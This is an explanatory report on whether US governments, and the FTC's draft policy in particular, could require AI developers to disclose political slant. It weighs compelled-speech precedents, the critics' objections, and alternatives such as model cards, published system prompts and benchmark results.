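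An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they could still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. Under the ruling, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome.

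The second case is *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called NIFLA. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court found the requirement probably unconstitutional because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

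A compulsory lean label would meet one part of this test because it would describe the company's own product, as in Zauderer. It would be harder to show that the label is uncontroversial, because people disagree about whether an answer on abortion or immigration is slanted and about how to measure slant.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the FTC's version is worse than an ordinary label because it would make a company profess a belief. The company would have to say it had put an ideological aim ahead of accuracy, even if it sincerely thought its choices made the answers better. The groups cite a 2015 appeals court decision against making companies "publicly condemn" themselves. That case concerned a rule that required some manufacturers to say their products had not been found free of minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

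The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cites a closer precedent, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In that case, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court saw this as forcing companies to state their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". A law requiring companies to report on an assistant's politics could meet the same objection.

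The FTC could answer that it isn't compelling anyone, because companies choose to promise accuracy and a company that makes no promise has nothing to correct. That would be a good answer if the draft concerned only explicit promises, but the FTC also finds an implied promise in the basic purpose of an AI system as a tool for solving problems. Any company that sold an assistant with an ideological aim would therefore have to change the assistant or carry the notice, even if it toned down its advertising.

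The table applies these cases to four invented disclosures. The last column is a prediction, since the cases did not involve AI slant.

| Disclosure | What it states | How easily a US government could require it |
|---|---|---|
| "Read the developer's instructions to this assistant here" | A fact about a text that already exists | Probably the easiest |
| "In this test, it gave only the case for abolition in 7 of 10 answers" | A fact about a test that people may dispute | Uncertain |
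| "This assistant leans left" | A judgement on a contested matter | Difficult |
| "This assistant puts ideology ahead of accuracy" | A confession about the company's aims | Very difficult |

These predictions could change for two reasons. The three groups acknowledge that recent cases have raised questions about how broadly Zauderer applies. Courts also haven't settled whether an assistant's answers are the company's protected speech. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. If other courts agreed, governments would have more freedom to regulate the answers themselves.

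The FTC's approach has a practical problem as well as a legal one. A persistent notice about a company's aims would appear beside answers on every subject, and warnings can make even accurate answers less persuasive. Someone who had just read that an assistant was not "designed to give the best answer possible" might reasonably ignore its good advice about vaccines.

### Where the critics disagree with one another

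CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the proposal drew opposition from across the political spectrum. The critics mostly agree that the FTC may act against false claims about what an AI product can do. Consumer Federation of America (2026) strongly supports using Section 5 against companies that deceive people about AI, but says this proposal would turn the commission into an "ideological shill". Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, likewise distinguishes performance claims that the FTC can verify from the accuracy of "ideological" speech.

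Szóka and colleagues show how difficult that separation can be. In 2004 campaigners asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC could not have enforced the 1922 Encyclopedia Americana's promise to be free of political prejudice or bias "of any kind" either. They consider "truth-seeking" and "helpful" to be puffery, the vague praise in advertising that the law doesn't treat as a factual claim.

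They contrast such slogans with a case about a book that promised a treatment for diabetes. The court would not judge whether the book's medical theory was sound, but it found two claims in the adverts misleading. The adverts said that the treatment had nothing to do with diet, although part of it was about diet, and that science had proved it could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although there was no evidence of such tests. Both claims could be shown to be wrong without settling a medical controversy.

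If a developer knows its assistant has a political slant and says nothing, its silence would probably not count as deception without good evidence that users expect balance and would choose differently if they knew. Szóka and colleagues explain that the FTC can sometimes presume that an omission matters to consumers, for instance when it concerns health, but otherwise needs evidence of what consumers expect. Hall's survey provides a little evidence, but it recorded which models people said they would use, not which ones they chose.

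Sayyed and Szóka both work for TechFreedom but disagree about the remedy. Szóka thinks the required disclosures are unconstitutional. Sayyed says the draft pursues a "sound goal by unsound means", and that aligning it with the FTC's 1983 policy on deception would fix it. The FTC would then need evidence of what companies had promised and what consumers expected. Sayyed also complains that the draft applies its disclosure principle "to one set of viewpoints but not another". The examples support him, since the FTC warns about companies that pursue "so-called 'equity'" or correct "historical injustices", and the passages that he and other critics quote include no matching example from the right.

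Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC says training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could itself break the law. The commission's main example is a Colorado law against discrimination by AI. Purnell and Thierer share the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state rules, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that some state laws raise free speech problems. Purnell, Thierer and Cato still want the commission to show restraint.

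Civil rights groups defend the state laws. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. The ACLU argues that choosing whom to hire or house is conduct, not speech, even when software makes the decision, so a state may ban discrimination in those choices. It adds that consumers may well expect an AI tool to obey anti-discrimination law, in which case complying with that law would not deceive them.

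*FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that a policy statement is not a rule and creates no new duties. The FTC would still have to prove each case in court. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF fear that companies would change their assistants' answers without waiting for a case, because the draft doesn't specify what an adequate notice would contain. A cautious company would avoid whatever it thought the current commission disliked, and a future commission under either party could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

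### Model cards, instructions and test results

The three groups support transparency and suggest three disclosures that might survive a legal challenge. The first is a model card, a short document about how a developer built and tested a model, which they compare to a nutrition label. The other two are the system prompt and the model's results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

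| Disclosure | What a user could learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Where the training text came from, which risks the developer found and how the model scored on tests | Whether this answer leaves out deterrence |
| System prompt | Whether the developer told the model to favour one side or present both | Slant from training text or human ratings |
| Benchmark results | How often the model favoured abolition in a standard test | Slant that the test doesn't cover, or that appears only with certain users |

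Many developers already publish model cards, but a study of 32,000 cards found that some were much more informative than others. A legal requirement could standardize the format. Requiring facts such as the sources of training data would be legally safer than requiring the developer's own assessment of bias, which calls for a contested judgement. But a statement such as "Trained on public web pages" is uncontroversial because it doesn't indicate which way the answers lean, which also makes it less useful to readers.

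Disclosing the system prompt would better address the concerns behind the executive order and the FTC's draft, since a developer could use the prompt to steer a model. Publishing it wouldn't require the company to characterise its own views, because the text already exists. Executive Order 14319 lets vendors disclose ideological judgements in this way. In a 2026 study cited by the three groups, 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts.

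Readers can't tell from a prompt how the model will behave. Researchers disagree about how reliably prompt instructions work, and an instruction to give balanced answers can be followed by a one-sided one. Companies can also change a prompt overnight, as happened with Grok, or publish only part of it. A law would need to cover all the instructions and require dated versions, so that readers could see what changed and when.

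Benchmark results come closest to describing slant because they are based on what the model writes. The three groups don't think the government should require them yet, because reviews have found that many AI benchmarks don't properly measure what they are meant to. GPT-5.5's scores for political slant support their caution, since they depended so much on the method. Lawmakers who named one test would in effect be choosing a score, and developers would soon learn to do well on that test.

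The disclosures that are easiest for governments to require are therefore the ones that reveal least about slant. Combining different kinds of disclosure would help more than any one alone. For example, if a prompt asks for balance but an outside test finds that the answers still favour abolition, a reader can infer that the slant probably comes from training and that the instruction hasn't fixed it.

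### Rules in Europe and the American states

Some existing laws require related disclosures. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A California law also requires developers to describe their training data. Neither law requires companies to tell users which way an answer leans.

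Colorado's law concerns discrimination in decisions about people, so it is not a precedent for slant labels either. A New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software is a closer model. The ACLU says such laws raise no First Amendment problem because they regulate employment decisions. An auditor can count how many men and women a hiring tool selects, but auditing answers about the death penalty would first require deciding what a fair answer contains. American courts are wary of letting the government decide that.

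### Enforcing what companies choose to publish

Compelled-speech law doesn't stop a developer from voluntarily publishing a lean label, or the FTC from punishing a false one. The commission has already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. Workado, for example, advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, and the FTC alleged that it was right only 53% of the time on general writing.

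A company that published a false score for political slant would be in much the same position. Suppose it reported that its assistant gave both sides of the death penalty debate in 95 of 100 test answers, but its own records showed 60. The FTC could prove the claim false without deciding what a balanced answer is or where the political centre lies. This works only if the company publishes its questions and scoring rules with the result. Companies would also have a reason to publish nothing, since the FTC would then have no score to check. Government buyers could offset this by asking every vendor for results on each topic and making them public. M-26-04 already allows agencies to request the results of bias tests, so they would mainly need to add a requirement to publish.
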